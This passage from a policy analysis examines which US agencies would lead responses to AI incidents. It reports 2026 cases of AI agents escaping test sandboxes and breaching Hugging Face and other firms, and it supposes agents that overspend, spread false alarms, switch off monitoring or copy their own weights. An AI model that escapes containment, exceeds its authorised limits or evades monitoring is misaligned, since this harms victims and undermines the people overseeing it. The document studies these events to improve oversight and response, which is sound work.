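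A payment is a less clear case. Suppose a manufacturer lets an agent pay suppliers from its bank account, up to a limit. During a parts shortage, the agent ignores the limit and spends $40 million on stock. This would probably count as a control incident.

Lawyers could argue that PPD-41 also applies because an unauthorised payment damages the integrity of the company's financial information, although the bank's records are accurate and nothing needs repairing. The bank's computers carried out a valid order from a system that the customer had authorised to use the account. The case for PPD-41 would be much stronger if the agent had made the same payment after stealing a manager's password to raise the limit, because it would then have broken through a security control.

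This hardly matters for one manufacturer, since its bank and its lawyers would deal with the loss, but it would matter if agents built on the same model overspent at two thousand companies in one afternoon. The FBI would suspect fraud, CISA would want to know whether someone had tampered with the model, and the Treasury would worry about the banks. If officials decided that this was not a cyber incident, PPD-41 would not assign any of them a lead role. HSPD-5 would put the Secretary of Homeland Security in charge of coordination, though the Treasury knows far more about payments. The President could, and probably would, choose the Treasury instead under PPD-44.

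PPD-41 fits even less well when an AI causes harm through its contact with people. Suppose a water company's AI customer service agent, acting on its own, uses the company's ordinary account to falsely tell a whole city that the water is poisoned, and frightened people crowd into hospitals. PPD-41 includes harm to public confidence and public health in its test for a *significant* cyber incident, but the event must first be a cyber incident, and here every computer has worked normally. The Environmental Protection Agency is responsible for the water sector and HHS for hospitals. The FBI would also be involved until someone had ruled out a real poisoning. With several agencies involved, the default lead would again be the Secretary of Homeland Security.

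Unauthorised movements of machinery are easier to classify than unauthorised payments or messages, because PPD-41 covers physical infrastructure that computers control. If an agent opens a dam's gates over a network, PPD-41 very probably applies.

Some control incidents will have harmed nobody when officials first hear of them. An agent might switch off monitoring inside its developer's network and copy its own weights to a server the company does not watch. This is probably a cyber incident, since the company can no longer trust its systems, but whether it is significant depends on what officials think the agent could do next. Officials might not hear of it at all. The joint guidance includes notifying the government among its ten practices, but companies are free to ignore it. The White House's AI framework also had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that their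 models cause before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

### When several plans apply at once

Suppose an AI agent, acting without anyone's instructions, gets into a power company's control systems and blacks out a region. PPD-41 gives the FBI, CISA and ODNI their three roles. The Department of Energy is responsible for the power sector and HHS for hospitals. If the President declares an emergency, FEMA leads relief, and HSPD-5 makes the Secretary of Homeland Security the coordinator of the whole domestic response.

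Most of these roles are compatible. For example, Energy can help engineers restore power while the FBI collects evidence. But agencies could disagree about decisions that affect everyone. The developer might offer to shut down the model for all its customers, which would stop the agent if no copies were running elsewhere. CISA might want that done immediately, while the FBI might ask for time to preserve evidence and HHS might object because hospitals use the same model. PPD-41 does not rank these concerns or give any agency the power to order or forbid the shutdown, so the developer would decide.

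PPD-41 requires a combined coordination group for an incident with physical effects like this one. The concept of operations that was supposed to explain how the group would work is unfinished. At the White House, the Cyber Response Group was to collaborate with separate groups for counterterrorism and domestic resilience. These arrangements bring the right people together but don't establish who decides when they disagree.

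A dispute would therefore go to the White House. CISA may have less influence there on AI than PPD-41 assumes, because it is not on the White House's AI task force (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). Experts told Geller that the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure companies without CISA.

Plans can also conflict when one incident leads to another months later. Suppose spies steal a model's weights in March, and in September intelligence suggests that a terrorist group is using the model to design a pathogen. The FBI and ODNI may want to keep the theft secret while they trace the thieves, but HHS may want to warn hospitals and the companies that make DNA to order. Under PPD-41, federal responders generally leave it to the victim, here the developer, to tell other companies. The FBI leads the investigation of both the theft and the plot, which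 gives the response some continuity, but it has no authority over HHS's warnings.

### Are plans organised by harm enough?

One could argue that AI incidents need no plan of their own, because existing plans already deal with the kinds of harm they would cause. A hospital without power needs generators whether a storm, a hacker or an AI agent caused the blackout. Agency staff also know the existing plans, and Hurricane Katrina showed that a new plan helps little until people have learned it. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan similarly recommends, as quoted by Raunak and Cihon, that the government build AI incident response into "existing incident response doctrine and best-practices". In their slides, Raunak and Cihon leave open whether AI incidents are any different and whether existing guidance is sufficient.

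The argument is convincing for relief work. If an AI-assisted attack spreads a disease, HHS would treat patients as it would in any other epidemic, and a special AI plan could easily get in the way.

But some federal plans and powers do depend on the cause of an incident. The FBI leads in an outbreak only if someone may have caused it deliberately. Energy law also distinguishes between causes. Since 2015 the Secretary of Energy has been able to order emergency measures to protect the power grid once the President declares a "grid security emergency". The grounds for declaring one are a physical attack, a geomagnetic storm, an electromagnetic pulse or a "malicious act" by electronic means. An AI malfunction would not qualify, and lawyers could dispute whether an agent that nobody instructed can act maliciously. The Secretary could still use an older power to order power stations to run during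 a shortage, whatever its cause.

Responders may also have to stop the cause while they deal with the harm. They wait for a hurricane to pass, but an AI agent could keep breaking into networks until someone shuts it down. The plan for oil spills lets the Coast Guard give orders to the company whose well is leaking, but no plan in force gives any agency that kind of authority over an AI developer. The government also has less expertise to draw on because, as the think tank CNAS (2025) observed, a handful of companies hold most of the technical knowledge of advanced AI. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, argued that comprehensive emergency protocols could help reduce the risks from failures of advanced AI.

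After its May workshop, which drew more than 400 people, NIST listed clearer coordination and responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). Clearer duties for companies would help responders find the right engineer quickly, but they would not determine which federal agency leads the response.

Plans organised by harm are weakest when the harm has not happened yet. If an AI system crossed a dangerous capability threshold but had not hurt anyone, HSPD-5 and PPD-44 could still supply a lead. But those directives only provide a way to choose a coordinator, and contain nothing about what the coordinator should do with the model. The Future Society, a nonprofit, makes the stronger claim that "no federal plan governs" what happens when a system crosses such a threshold.

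*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a trigger that does not require harm. Before releasing a frontier system, its developer would write a "national security case", a set of claims about why the system is safe enough. Anything that weakens one of those claims would count as an incident. If a company had claimed that its model could not help a novice make a pathogen, one convincing test showing that it could would count. The company would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours, and the agency would coordinate emergency containment if necessary. This trigger could produce many minor reports, because almost any new way around a safeguard weakens some claim. It would also work only if developers made their claims specific enough to disprove.

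## What did the AI incidents of 2026 show about who responds?

In the best-documented AI incident of 2026, the victim handled most of the response itself. Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, found AI agents inside its systems in July, contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement. The agents were from OpenAI, which reportedly did not notice what they were doing until after the FBI had heard of the attack. The FBI's early involvement fits PPD-41, which makes the FBI the lead for investigations. It is uncertain what help CISA gave, or whether officials formed a Unified Coordination Group.

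### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well its agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, could carry out cyberattacks. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that OpenAI's researchers had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity and confined the agents to an environment that was meant to have no internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. Nobody seems to have told them to do this, so the event was a control incident for OpenAI and a cyber incident for Hugging Face.

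Fortune (2026) put together a rough timeline of the attack from the companies' disclosures. Hugging Face later found that the agents had been active for days beforehand, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| More than four days before the main attack | The agents are already active on the internet |
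| About two and a half days before it | At least one agent is inside Hugging Face's systems |
| 9–13 July | The agents take more than 17,600 actions, most of which fail |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. It found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets, and promised to contact any partners or customers whose data the breach had affected. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

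People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed its agents' activity only after someone had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Hugging Face probably made the report. If this account is right, the FBI, which is responsible for finding the culprit, knew of the attack before OpenAI did, even though OpenAI was running the agents.

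Several important dates were still missing in late July. Arnold and Llerena asked how OpenAI had detected the breach, how long that had taken and how quickly it had then alerted the affected organisations. Without the dates, it is impossible to tell whether the FBI led OpenAI to identify the AI agents as its own or OpenAI recognised them from Hugging Face's announcement.

Accounts of the attack's speed also differ. Axios relayed a Bloomberg report that the models needed only hours for work that would have taken a human hacker weeks, while the attack took place over four days according to Hugging Face's dates. Both could be true if the hours refer only to the most damaging part. Either way, the attack had been over for three days when Hugging Face announced it, so a UCG formed in response to the announcement could have dealt only with the aftermath. An alert when the agents first reached the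 internet would have been much more useful, but neither company seems to have noticed them then.

The breach was probably not a *significant* cyber incident under PPD-41. Arnold and Llerena describe limited financial harm and no injuries. Officials could have argued that the intrusion threatened public confidence or the economy because the platform supplies models to so many other organisations. But with no sign of tampering, they could also reasonably have rated the breach below level 3. PPD-41 would then not have called for formal lead agencies or a UCG, and the FBI and CISA would have done their usual work without them. The FBI should still have told CISA about the breach, as it did after the Colonial Pipeline attack.

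The FBI's task changed once OpenAI came forward. The Record reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, and the company's chief executive, Clement Delangue, strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Since federal hacking law generally depends on intent, the FBI may have known the source but had no obvious crime to investigate. Finding the source was useful even if no one had broken the law, because Hugging Face could lock the agents out of its own systems but only OpenAI could shut them down.

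### Did anyone have to report it?

OpenAI may have had no legal duty to disclose the breach. California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which all three define the same way. According to Arnold and Llerena, three of the four categories in that definition require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to produce it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

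All of these conditions have to hold at once. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skills, not to see whether the agents would attack a real company, so the condition about the test's purpose was arguably met. It is debatable whether the agents deceived anyone, since they may only have used every means they could find to finish the task. Arnold and Llerena think the increased risk of catastrophe would be the hardest condition to show.

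A report under these laws would also have done little to help a federal response. It would have gone to a state, and it would have had to include little more than the date and a short summary. Some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about how companies use AI models internally. Arnold and Llerena expect the federal government to lead when an incident raises serious national security concerns, so the agency that receives a report may have no part in the response.

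In 2022, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which requires CISA to make companies in critical sectors report cyber incidents. CISA's rule was still waiting for White House review on 10 November 2026, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). The rule might not have helped much in July even if it had been in force, because Congress wrote the law for companies that suffer an incident, and it does not obviously apply to a developer whose agents attack someone else.

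Arnold and Llerena want broader reporting duties, but they think deadlines could be relaxed for many events like the Hugging Face breach. Where quick reporting would hinder containment, they suggest a simple notice first and a full report later. That is sensible if the aim is to learn from incidents. But if agents are still breaking into other companies' systems, even the simple notice has to arrive within hours, because the victims may not know whose agents they are.

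### The cases at Anthropic, Google and Meta

Johnson reported in CyberScoop that, by October, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had also disclosed that their models had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations or websites. Johnson cited a Wall Street Journal report that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, and an NPR report that Meta's AI had breached an outside firm during a security test. It is uncertain which federal agencies heard about these cases, or whether the developers or the victims told them.

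Many researchers at the AI companies thought it possible that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes had happened over the summer, though this was a guess. If it is even roughly right, developers missed or kept quiet about most of the escapes, and no federal agency could have responded to those.

PPD-41 lets officials treat a group of related incidents as one. The summer's break-ins involved different developers and victims, but they may have shared a cause. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, both partly blamed the break-ins on companies deliberately lowering their safeguards during tests. Officials who agreed could have handled the break-ins together and pressed every developer to change how it ran its tests.

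Private organisations did some of the work after these incidents. Critics told CyberScoop that OpenAI and Anthropic relied too heavily on a few little-known groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, both to test their models and to respond to incidents like the Hugging Face breach, and asked why the companies did not use established incident response firms. Private response is not unique to AI, since Colonial Pipeline also hired a private firm and declined CISA's technical help, but Colonial was the victim. When the company whose agents caused the damage chooses the investigator, the victim and the government have more reason to want an independent one.

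Congress mostly debated what AI companies should have to do. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to set safety standards and to test models more rigorously for security threats, including their ability to escape from test environments (Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). At a House Oversight hearing on 2 December, Democrats promised investigations and new rules, and lawmakers were already preparing bills.

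The speakers at that hearing, nearly five months after the Hugging Face breach, had different agencies in mind. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, wanted to know where existing laws on hacking, fraud and theft, which the Justice Department enforces, fell short before Congress passed new ones. Chilson suggested the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive trade practices, and argued that the hacks "trace back to human decisions" about how to design and supervise the tests. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress to make companies report serious incidents to "any relevant federal regulators", wording that left open which agency should receive the report.

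### The October guidance

On 16 October, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026), the government's most detailed advice so far on securing AI tests. It sets out ten practices in five stages.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Build organisational and staff readiness |
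| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence<br>6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting the agents |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify government<br>10. Share information publicly |

All ten are voluntary. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though companies that use such agents may also find them relevant. The guidance calls for developers to build ways to stop an agent quickly, run drills and work with independent auditors. According to Johnson, it also calls for senior executives to be more involved in deciding whether to pause or restart a project.

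The ninth practice, "Notify Government", bears most directly on who responds. In its press release about the guidance, NSA encourages companies to report incidents but does not name an agency to contact, so a developer has to look for one in the detailed text of the practice. If AI agents have broken into a computer system, the choice of agency matters less, because PPD-41 requires whichever agency hears first to alert the others. But PPD-41 may not apply if the agents have made payments or sent false warnings without harming any computer, and an agency that heard about such an event might not pass the report on.

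CISA is the only PPD-41 lead agency among the three authors. The FBI is not an author, although it heard of the Hugging Face breach before OpenAI reportedly noticed it and would depend on the evidence that developers should keep under the fifth practice.

The agencies advise developers to set criteria for scoring the severity of control incidents, but list severity scores as an area for future work. Until developers share a scale, one company could call an escape severe while another calls the same kind of escape minor. Officials also couldn't quickly relate either rating to their own scale for cyber incidents.

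On 2 November, NIST published IR 8621, the report on its May workshop. According to NIST's summary, the report gathers participants' views on current practice, gaps in preparedness and the roles of organisations that manage AI incidents. It proposes to clarify the responsibilities of companies and users, not those of federal agencies. NIST also plans to update its general guidelines for responding to cyber incidents, and lists evidence collection and information sharing as further work.

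These jobs suit a standards institute, which cannot direct the FBI or CISA. They also match the White House's AI Action Plan, which, as quoted by Raunak and Cihon, gave NIST the job of working with industry to bring AI into standards and response frameworks.

At the same workshop, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, distinguished reporting from response in its slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It defined reporting as a company's formal notice to a designated authority after an incident, and response as containing and recovering from the incident in real time. The Forum listed regulators among the key actors for reporting, but only companies' internal teams and the affected parties for response. It warned against assuming that "reporting mandates substitute for response capability".

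The Forum's members have an interest in keeping mandatory reporting narrow, but the warning is sound. After the FBI receives a report about an agent, someone still has to find out whose it is and reach an engineer who can shut it down.

### What the victims get

The October guidance addresses victims in its eighth practice, which covers coordination with affected parties. NIST, NSA and CISA also advise developers to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. Parnes (2026) nonetheless argued in a TechRadar opinion article, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed.

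Such a channel would have been somewhat useful to Hugging Face. It did not know whose agents had attacked it, but only a few companies were likely candidates, and it could have contacted each of them. Each developer could then have checked its own tests.

But the criticism is fair in one important respect. The guidance is for the companies that run the agents, and it does not require a developer to give a victim its logs, help with repairs or pay for the damage. Hugging Face was also an unusually capable victim, an AI company that detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI systems. In its account of the attack, which Fortune quoted, the company noted that attacks by agents increase the amount of evidence defenders have to interpret. A small manufacturer or a hospital would probably need outside help to make sense of 17,600 actions, and might not discover the intruder at all.

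For that kind of victim, CISA's role in leading asset response could matter more than anything in the guidance. But CISA could not easily provide the developer's knowledge of what its agent was trying to do and which other systems it had accessed.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

The two companies' disclosure of 5 December began differently because this time they told the government first. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They believe the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.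 Both companies will switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, sooner than planned.

It is uncertain which agency the companies told first and which coordinated the government's response. The NSA was probably involved before the announcement. On 2 December it urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their own switch to the newer standards, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The United States also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

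The companies could give this warning because they knew what their models had found. In July, OpenAI reportedly did not know what its agents were doing, so even a strict duty to notify the government would not have produced an early warning without better monitoring.

PPD-41 could cover the cryptographic weaknesses as exploitable flaws, but its division of work suits them poorly. The FBI has no intruder to investigate unless someone exploits the weaknesses. CISA can warn companies, but the remedy is for a vast number of organisations to replace their encryption, which could take years. Much of the relevant expertise is at NSA, which advises the most sensitive government networks, and at NIST, which publishes the encryption standards, but PPD-41 gives neither agency a lead role.

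## Have the White House's 2026 decisions settled who leads?

No White House decision published by early December 2026 appears to name an agency to lead the response to an AI incident. President Trump's orders give agencies related jobs, such as testing models before release and getting software flaws repaired. In October Trump also chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate AI policy. Clayton could easily end up running the response to a serious incident. The public documents do not give him that job, although a classified plan might.

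Policymaking, model testing, information sharing and incident response are easy to confuse. Policymakers decide what agencies and companies should do in general. Testers measure what a model can do, usually before its release. Sharing information on flaws helps companies fix their software before anyone attacks it. Incident response starts after something has gone wrong, when someone has to decide within hours which agencies will act and what they will do first.

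| Decision | Main assignments | Kind of work | Lead for responding to an AI incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | NIST works with industry on response standards; CISA's playbooks cover AI | Setting standards | None |
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026 | Treasury runs a clearinghouse for software flaws; NSA designates powerful models; CISA issues directives to civilian agencies | Sharing information on flaws, testing models, protecting federal networks | None |
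| NSPM-11, 5 June 2026 | Military and intelligence agencies adopt AI and secure it | Making policy, mostly for the government's own systems | None in the public text |
| Super Intelligence Force, 4 October 2026 | Clayton coordinates; a Pentagon official builds a reporting system | Making policy, collecting reports | None announced |

### The 2025 action plan

The AI Action Plan has a short passage on incident response, which aims to limit the damage to essential services if AI systems fail. It recommends that NIST work with AI and cybersecurity companies to include AI in the standards, frameworks and equipment that response teams use. It also calls for changes to CISA's playbooks, the step-by-step instructions that civilian agencies follow after a breach, so that, for example, an agency's security chief would have to consult its chief AI officer. The Defense Department, Homeland Security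 and ODNI would encourage people to share information about vulnerabilities in AI systems.

All of this is preparation. NIST would lead the work on standards, but it would not send anyone to an incident or direct other agencies there. The playbooks mainly cover breaches of the government's own networks, where PPD-41 already makes the affected agency responsible for keeping its services running.

A new lead may have seemed unnecessary because the plan recommends including AI incidents in existing doctrine, and the agencies that already lead under that doctrine would continue to do so. That works for an AI-driven break-in, but not for an AI agent that overspends or sends out false warnings without harming a computer, because existing doctrine has no specific plan for such an event.

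NIST did act on its part of the plan. Its November report on incident management, which NIST says stems from the plan, covers harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions as well as attacks on AI systems.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called together the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced Mythos, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices, noted that the Treasury had played very little part in AI policy six months earlier.

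The order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". AI companies and infrastructure operators can choose to join. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws, so that teams do not duplicate scans, and checks that the flaws are real. It then helps prioritize and distribute repairs. The Treasury must consult the National Cyber Director, NSA and CISA.

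This work could overlap with a response. Suppose criminals use an AI model to find a flaw in hospital software and exploit it before the clearinghouse has arranged a repair. CISA leads the effort to help the hospitals and warn other users of the software under PPD-41, and the order makes the Treasury the leader of the body that sets priorities for repairs. The two agencies would probably cooperate, but the order does not specify whether the Treasury's role changes once an attack is under way.

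The order also creates a category of "covered frontier models". Officials develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and set a threshold. The NSA Director then determines which models are above it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, CISA and others. Developers can volunteer a model for this assessment. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

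It is hard to tell even who leads the testing. The order makes the Treasury, the Pentagon (through NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) jointly responsible for the test and the voluntary arrangements. Horizon calls the Treasury a co-lead on both. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the lead agency first for each task, and it puts NSA first for the test and the Treasury first for the voluntary arrangements. The Research Service also found that the appropriate roles for some technical work, including the test, were unclear.

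The order sets out no response if NSA finds that a model is dangerous. NSA can share its assessment with the developer but gains no power to delay the release, and the order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence. The test also measures only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that tended to escape from its developer's controls, might fall below the threshold.

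In June the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to one frontier model, Horizon reported. The Congressional Research Service wrote in July that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, probably the same case. Neither of the June documents gave Commerce's export control bureau a task. It probably became involved because it had a legal power officials could use. An AI incident could easily draw in an unexpected agency for the same reason, though export controls would be of limited use against an AI agent causing damage inside the United States.

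CISA's main new task was to issue binding directives within 30 days to speed up the defence of civilian federal networks. These directives bind agencies, not AI companies. CISA must also help infrastructure operators such as rural hospitals and community banks obtain security tools, including some of the covered models. The tools may prevent incidents or help victims recover, but neither task changes CISA's role in leading a response.

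The order gives NIST only a consulting role. The Treasury, NSA and CISA must consult the Secretary of Commerce, through NIST's director, about the test and the voluntary arrangements. Many expected NIST to have a larger role because its testing centre, then called CAISI and now CAISSI, already had agreements with the leading developers. In under a year, NIST went from leading the action plan's work on response standards to being one of several agencies that others consult about testing. The White House could move other AI duties just as quickly.

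The order's section on crime comes closest to the FBI's work. The Attorney General must prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI, including AI agents, to break into computers illegally. The section relies on existing criminal laws, so it would not resolve the doubt about intent when an agent breaks in unprompted.

The order does not mention PPD-41, and it leaves every agency's legal authority unchanged. The FBI, CISA and ODNI therefore keep their roles in a significant cyber incident, whether or not AI is involved.

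### A definition of AI incident response

Three days later, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in military and intelligence work. It went to the heads of the agencies that would matter most in a crisis, including the FBI and Homeland Security, though not Commerce. It also defines "AI incident response", so readers might expect it to name a lead agency.

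The definition covers preparing for, detecting, analysing, repairing and recovering from "intentional or unintentional performance degradation or data loss or spillage of AI systems", which includes both malfunctions and attacks. But the term does not appear anywhere else in the public text, so the text does not assign this work to anyone.

The definition would also fit some incidents badly, because it covers cases where the AI system itself has broken down or lost data. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were skillfully pursuing the answers to a test, so their performance had not obviously degraded. Lawyers could call their escape a malfunction, but the definition seems better suited to a military system that starts misreading images or leaking secret files.

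That focus makes sense in a memorandum about AI that the government itself uses. Most of the tasks in NSPM-11 concern buying AI models, training staff and obtaining computing power. Two of the tasks could help in a response to an AI incident. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the federal workforce, must begin setting up a reserve of outside AI experts to support the government. NSA's AI Security Center must build partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI, which can include sharing intelligence on threats and making data centres safer. The public text does not specify who would call up the experts in an emergency, or who would direct them.

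The memorandum also requires military and intelligence agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or substantially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If a developer discovered that agents built on its model were breaking into other companies and wanted to shut the model down for every customer at once, it might need approval to switch off the military's version. The memorandum does not specify which official would give that approval, and the developer might lose hours finding out.

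NSPM-11, like the executive order, preserves every agency's legal authority. It replaces a Biden-era memorandum on AI and national security but does not change PPD-41.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and named Clayton to lead it. It will coordinate federal work to keep the United States ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The announcement came days after AI executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

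Four officials lead the force:

- Clayton, who became Director of National Intelligence in August after serving as a federal prosecutor in New York and chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026);
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer;
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission;
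- Scott Kupor, director of OPM, the agency setting up the reserve of AI experts.

Of PPD-41's three lead agencies, only ODNI has an official among the four.

The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, starting a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It also commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The last is the closest to AI control incidents, but a report on risks would not by itself put anyone in charge of responding to such incidents.

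The charter appears to be mainly about policy. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), an AFP story based on Wall Street Journal reporting, says the task force must report on AI's risks and opportunities within the 120 days. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials did not discuss any new laws or rules at the first meeting.

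The force's work on incident reporting comes closest to an operational duty. Michael is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about hacks, breaches, jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and other problems. The same week, the four leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". According to Stan, the force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

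PPD-41 might not have covered that case. If the model filled in an ordinary online form, it may not have harmed any computer, in which case the existing cyber lead agencies would have had no formal role. The force could therefore be useful for incidents that existing plans miss. But the leaders reacted publicly with a general warning to companies, and there is no sign that they directed other agencies' handling of the applications.

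In November, the task force discussed how to get companies in critical sectors to report AI-powered cyberattacks, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*. The law that supports cyber information sharing was due to expire the following month. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on the website of the software company Emergent, says the task force also urged agencies to limit the liability of AI companies that report critical incidents. If that account is right, the task force was relying on other agencies to use their own powers, as a policy group normally would.

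Better reporting would help whoever leads, but it could add to the confusion about whom to call. A hospital that suffers an AI-driven attack can already contact the FBI or CISA. Michael, a Pentagon official, would build a separate reporting channel for AI companies. Someone would have to make sure a developer's report about a runaway agent reached the people helping the agent's victims.

The Justice Department meanwhile created its own Super Intelligence Task Force to keep the technology from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad" (Bonk, 2026, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*). The task force could help the FBI pursue criminals and spies who use AI. It would have a smaller role when an AI agent acts without a bad actor behind it. It also cannot assign duties to other departments.

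No later presidential order naming a response lead appears to have followed by early December.

### Does naming Clayton settle the matter?

In practice, the decisions may have settled who leads. A lead agency gets no new legal powers, so much of its influence comes from access to the President, which Clayton has through the force. After SolarWinds and the Colonial Pipeline attack, the White House chose who would coordinate the response once each crisis had begun. Clayton would be an obvious choice in the next serious AI incident, because the AI companies would already know him and the first reports of the problem might come through his colleague's reporting system.

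Clayton's other jobs strengthen this argument. He heads ODNI, which leads intelligence support under PPD-41, and is reportedly running the National Cyber Director's office for now. If so, one person oversees the intelligence work, the White House's cyber policy office and the main AI task force. Trump would only need to tell the other agencies to coordinate with him.

But as far as the public record shows, Trump has not told them to do that in an incident. The announcement of 4 October concerns American leadership in AI and the interests of the public, which is different work from coordinating a response. It seems too general to count as designating a lead agency under PPD-44. The charter's 120-day period also suggests that the force is meant to finish a report, although it could continue after February.

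Clayton's several jobs could also create a conflict of interest. Suppose spies steal a model's weights. ODNI wants to keep the theft quiet while it tracks the thieves, and CISA wants to warn other developers at once. If they cannot agree, the dispute goes to the White House, where Clayton might be the official who advises on it, even though his own agency is one of the two sides.

Naming the head of a White House task force also does not always settle who leads. In the early months of Covid-19, Alex Azar lost the overall lead within a month of becoming chairman of one. Clayton's position could be just as temporary if an AI incident turned into an epidemic or a long blackout, because HHS or the Energy Department would then have much more of the work to do.

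The published documents therefore support the narrower reading that Trump has named a coordinator for AI policy but has not assigned the operational lead for AI incidents. The older directives, PPD-41, PPD-44 and HSPD-5, still determine who leads. Clayton is probably the most likely person for the White House to turn to, but the FBI, CISA and the AI companies cannot treat that guess as an instruction.

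### What a classified plan could change

The government may have settled the question in secret. NSPM-11 called for a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues" within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. The annex might well use the definitions in the main text, which would explain why the White House defined AI incident response without publicly assigning it to anyone. The definition could also be left over from an earlier draft. Public sources don't show which explanation is right, or whether officials finished the annex on time.

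Even if the annex names a lead agency, it may not cover every kind of incident. It belongs to a memorandum about military and intelligence uses of AI, so it could easily cover only the government's own systems. An annex about incidents such as a compromised Pentagon model would leave open who coordinates the response when a commercial agent misleads a city about its water supply.

Secrecy would also make the assignment less useful. A classified plan could work well among the FBI, NSA and ODNI, whose staff have the clearances to read it. But a state governor, a hospital or a small AI company would not know whom to call, and Obama's officials published PPD-41 to solve that problem. Limited circulation also kept PPD-44 from many officials who had duties under it.

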